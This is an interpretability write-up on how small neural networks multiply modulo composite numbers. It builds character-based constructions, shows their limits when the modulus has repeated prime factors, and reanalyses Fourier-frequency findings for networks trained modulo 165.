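When no prime divides n more than once, we can construct each of them by choosing one function for each prime q dividing n and multiplying the chosen functions. Each function is either one of the q−1 waves, set to 0 at multiples of q, or the constant 1. These are the options for the two primes of 15.

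| Choice for 3 | 0 mod 3 | 1 mod 3 | 2 mod 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| k = 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

| Choice for 5 | 0 mod 5 | 1 mod 5 | 2 mod 5 | 4 mod 5 | 3 mod 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| k = 1 | 0 | 1 | i | −1 | −i |
| k = 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| k = 3 | 0 | 1 | −i | −1 | i |

The constant and the wave with k = 0 differ only at the multiples of the prime. A character that uses the constant for 3 ignores the remainder modulo 3 and can still carry information about multiples of 3, whereas one that uses any wave for 3 is 0 at those multiples.

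Three choices for the prime 3 and five for the prime 5 give 15 characters. In general, each prime factor q of n allows q choices, and multiplying these gives n characters.

No other functions satisfy the multiplication rule. Since F(x) = F(x · 1) = F(x)F(1) and F is not 0 everywhere, F(1) must be 1. Any x is a product of residues, one for each prime q, where the residue for q equals x modulo q and 1 modulo all the other primes. For example, 12 is 6 · 7 modulo 15, where 6 is 0 modulo 3 and 1 modulo 5, and 7 is 1 modulo 3 and 2 modulo 5. F(x) is the product of its values at these residues, so F is a product of functions f, one for each prime, and each f satisfies the multiplication rule modulo its own prime.

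For a given prime q, the value of f at a primitive root determines f at all nonzero residues, and this value must be one of the q−1 complex numbers whose (q−1)th power is 1. Since f(0) = f(0)f(y) for every y, either f(0) is 0, which gives one of the q−1 waves, or f(y) is 1 for every y, including 0, which gives the constant function. There are therefore exactly q possibilities for f.

The n characters are also independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. A candidate c is the right answer exactly when it matches at every prime, so [x = c] is the product of the prime tests. Multiplying out this product gives a sum of characters with fixed coefficients. For candidate 9 modulo 15, it is

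[x = 9] = (1 − χ₀(x)) · ¼(χ₀(x) − χ₁(x) + χ₂(x) − χ₃(x)),

where the wave in the first bracket belongs to 3 and the four in the second belong to 5. The characters can therefore produce the function that is 1 at a single residue and 0 elsewhere, for any residue, and so they can produce every function on the n residues. Fewer than n functions could not do this, so none of the n characters is superfluous.

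The same formula gives the network's output weights. For 7 · 12, the first bracket is 1 because 12 is a multiple of 3. Since 7 and 12 are both 2 modulo 5, χₖ(7)χₖ(12) equals χₖ(4), which is 1 for even k and −1 for odd k. For candidate 9, the second bracket is therefore ¼ · 4 = 1, so its logit is 1, and all other candidates get 0.

A quadratic network needs 35 hidden units to do this when the modulus is 15 and 467 when it is 165. The number never exceeds 3n, because a real character takes at most two hidden units and a complex pair takes six. The additive version uses only characters with a wave for at most one prime, so it is smaller but has a smaller margin. The same trade-off appeared when a network multiplying modulo a prime used only a few frequencies.

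### Repeated prime factors

The construction requires n to be a product of different primes, and 9 = 3 · 3 is not. Both factors give the same remainder, so the remainders can't distinguish 0, 3 and 6, which are all 0 modulo 3.

There are also too few characters. Let F be a character modulo 9. If F(0) is not 0, then F is 1 everywhere, as before. If F(0) = 0, then F(3)² = F(9) = F(0) = 0, so F(3) is 0, and F(6) is 0 for the same reason. F can then be nonzero only on the six units, whose logarithms allow six waves. Including the constant, there are 7 characters for 9 residues, and each character has the same value at 0, 3 and 6.

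Chen and colleagues quote a theorem about monoids (sets with an associative multiplication and an identity) that gives the same count. Only classes that are groups contribute characters, one for each of their members. Modulo 15, the four groups contribute 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15. Modulo 9, the units contribute 6 and zero contributes 1. The class {3, 6} contributes none because all products of its members are 0, which is outside the class, so it isn't a group.

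A network whose input weights combine only these 7 characters can get at most 57 of the 81 products modulo 9 right (70 percent), whatever its later layers do. It can distinguish all the units, so it may get all 36 of their products right. But it can't distinguish 0, 3 and 6, so it gives the same answer when each is multiplied by a given unit. Those three products are all different, so at most one answer is right. This allows at most 12 correct answers, 6 for each order of the factors. The remaining 9 pairs contain no unit, and their product is always 0, so the network can get them all right.

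About 39 percent of all whole numbers have a repeated prime factor, so this case isn't rare. But the limit applies only to characters, since a network can always store the whole table. In a quadratic network, two hidden units can compute the product [a = 3] · [b = 5], which is 1 for the input pair (3, 5) and 0 for every other pair. With two hidden units for each of the n² input pairs, the network can reproduce any table, even a random one. Such a network doesn't generalize, because each input pair has its own hidden units and training on one pair doesn't improve the output for the others.

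For the modulus 9, there is also a compact solution between these two. Let m(x) be 1 if x is 3 or 6 and 0 otherwise. Let t(x) be 1 at 3, −1 at 6 and 0 otherwise. Together with the 7 characters, these two functions are enough to distinguish all 9 residues. They do not satisfy the rule for characters, but they come close:

m(ab) = m(a)χ₀(b) + χ₀(a)m(b)

t(ab) = t(a)s(b) + s(a)t(b)

Here χ₀ is 1 at the units and 0 elsewhere, and s is the quadratic character modulo 3, which is 1, −1 and 0 for the remainders 1, 2 and 0. For 6 · 5, the second formula gives (−1) · (−1) + 0 · 0 = 1. This is correct, because 30 is 3 modulo 9 and t is 1 at 3. A quadratic network can compute the four additional products with eight hidden units.

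| Hidden units in a quadratic network | n = 15 | n = 165 | n = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per prime | 15 | 43 | impossible |
| All characters | 35 | 467 | impossible |
| Characters with m and t | not needed | not needed | 25 |
| Lookup table | 450 | 54,450 | 162 |

So a repeated factor in the modulus rules out a solution made only of waves, but it doesn't rule out every small solution. We don't know whether training finds anything like the 25-unit network.

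### What networks learn modulo 165

Chen and colleagues seem to be the only researchers to have looked closely inside networks that multiply modulo a composite number, though a smaller study could easily have gone unnoticed. Their composite moduli were 143, 154 and 165, none of which has a repeated prime factor. In their main example, 165, the network generalized after a delay, as networks do for prime moduli.

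They sorted the 165 residues into their eight classes, ordered each class by its own logarithms, and applied a Fourier transform to the embedding. A class whose group is not cyclic needs a separate logarithm for each cyclic part, so it also needs a multidimensional transform. In the five largest classes, a few frequencies contained almost all the energy. The last column of the table shows how well characters at these frequencies explained the logits.

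| Residues in the class | Size | Main frequencies | Share of energy | Logit variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 80 | 8 of 79 | 97.0% | 71.2% |
| Divisible by 3 only | 40 | 7 of 39 | 96.8% | 76.5% |
| Divisible by 5 only | 20 | 5 of 19 | 95.0% | 86.9% |
| Divisible by 11 only | 8 | 4 of 7 | 99.1% | 86.8% |
| Divisible by 3 and 5 only | 10 | 4 of 9 | 94.3% | 95.2% |

Concentration is most impressive for the units, because a flat spectrum would put only 10 percent of the energy in 8 of their 79 frequencies. For the eight residues divisible by 11 only, a flat spectrum would put 57 percent in 4 of the 7 frequencies.

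Chen and colleagues suggest that the network reuses the frequencies of the cyclic parts instead of learning new ones for each class. For example, in one embedding dimension, the classes for 3 and 5 have the same frequencies along the axis for the logarithm modulo 11.

The numbers of main frequencies support this more strongly than the paper points out. Suppose each wave depends on the logarithm for a single prime, with one wave for 3, three for 5 and four for 11. All eight would then be visible among the units, but the waves for each prime would disappear among the multiples of that prime. This gives the following counts.

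| Residues in the class | Waves that remain | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 1 + 3 + 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Divisible by 3 only | 3 + 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Divisible by 5 only | 1 + 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Divisible by 11 only | 1 + 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Divisible by 3 and 5 only | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Three assumed numbers reproduce all five counts. Two of them, one wave for 3 and three waves for 5, are the maximum possible, so only the waves for 11 would be selected from a larger set.

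The size of the embedding is also consistent with this explanation. The eight waves take eight dimensions, and three more can record a residue's divisibility by 3, 5 and 11. Over ten seeds, Chen and colleagues needed 9 to 11 dimensions to account for 95 percent of the embedding's variance. That is within the range of 7 to 13 they needed for the prime 113, so zero divisors did not make the embedding noticeably larger.

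This arithmetic suggests that the embedding is more like the additive network, which has one logarithm per prime, than the network that uses all 165 characters. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the computation, because the hidden units could still combine waves for different primes. Such combinations might account for some of the 29 percent of logit variance that the main characters leave unexplained among the units, although Chen and colleagues consider other causes.

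Waves for single primes would also show up without any sorting. A function of the remainder modulo 11 repeats every 11 steps in integer order, so its ordinary spectrum contains only multiples of 165/11 = 15. Waves for the three primes together can use only eight ordinary frequencies between 1 and 82: 15, 30, 33, 45, 55, 60, 66 and 75. Chen and colleagues saw some periodic bands in integer order but found them difficult to interpret. For a prime modulus, the same kind of wave would spread over the whole spectrum.

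### Does the network choose a class first?

Chen and colleagues propose a two-step account in which the network first finds the class of the product and then compares candidates. A candidate may have no inverse modulo a composite number, so the comparison uses its inverse within the class instead. For example, the inverse of 12 within its class modulo 15 is 3.

The attention patterns cited for the first step come mainly from the first of the four heads, while the other three show finer patterns within classes. The matrix that determines what the first head passes on has few effective dimensions, since 4 of its 32 singular values account for 95 percent of its variance. Its main directions closely match those of each class's embedding in about as many dimensions as the class has main frequencies.

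These observations are compatible with a two-step algorithm but don't require one. In the networks built from characters, no part selects a class. A wave for 3 is 0 at every multiple of 3 and drops out of the calculation there, so the activity of the hidden units changes at class boundaries even without that step. If the classes share the same waves, we would also expect the alignment with several classes at once.

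Chen and colleagues also trained a network without attention, which received the two embeddings side by side. It generalized faster than the transformer and performed equally well. The network could still be choosing a class in a separate step in its hidden layer, but the task doesn't need attention for that step.

An ablation could test whether the network uses a separate logarithm for each prime. If it does, removing the four waves for 11 from the embedding, while keeping the information about which residues are multiples of 11, should leave the answers correct modulo 15 but often wrong modulo 11. For products of units, only about one answer in ten should be right.

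*Prime Fourier Embeddings* (2026) describes a similar experiment on addition. Its networks add modulo products of two or three of the primes 3, 5, 7 and 11, using features for every prime from 3 to 23. Removing the features for a prime that divides the modulus lowered accuracy by 29 to 88 percentage points. Removing those for any other prime had no statistically detectable effect in 77 percent of configurations. Networks can therefore use a Chinese remainder decomposition, at least if their features already separate the primes. But addition doesn't depend on this decomposition in the same way, because the residues modulo n always form a single cycle under addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* found that networks learned much the same solutions whether the modulus was a prime, a power of 2 or another composite number.

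### Composite moduli with repeated factors

Chen and colleagues leave moduli with repeated prime factors to future work. The most suggestive result comes from a related task. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025), a model learned to compute a^b modulo c, where c was part of the input and could be as large as 100. Between epochs 1,725 and 1,750, its accuracy rose from 20 to 100 percent for the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92, the four multiples of 23 in that range.

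By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainder modulo 23 and the remainder modulo 2, 3 or 4 together determine the answer modulo 46, 69 or 92, respectively. The smaller remainder is much easier to learn, so a model that had just learned to exponentiate modulo 23 could improve on all four moduli at once. This could explain the timing, but the timing alone doesn't show that it happened. The model did reach full accuracy modulo 92, even though 92 = 2² · 23 has a repeated prime factor.
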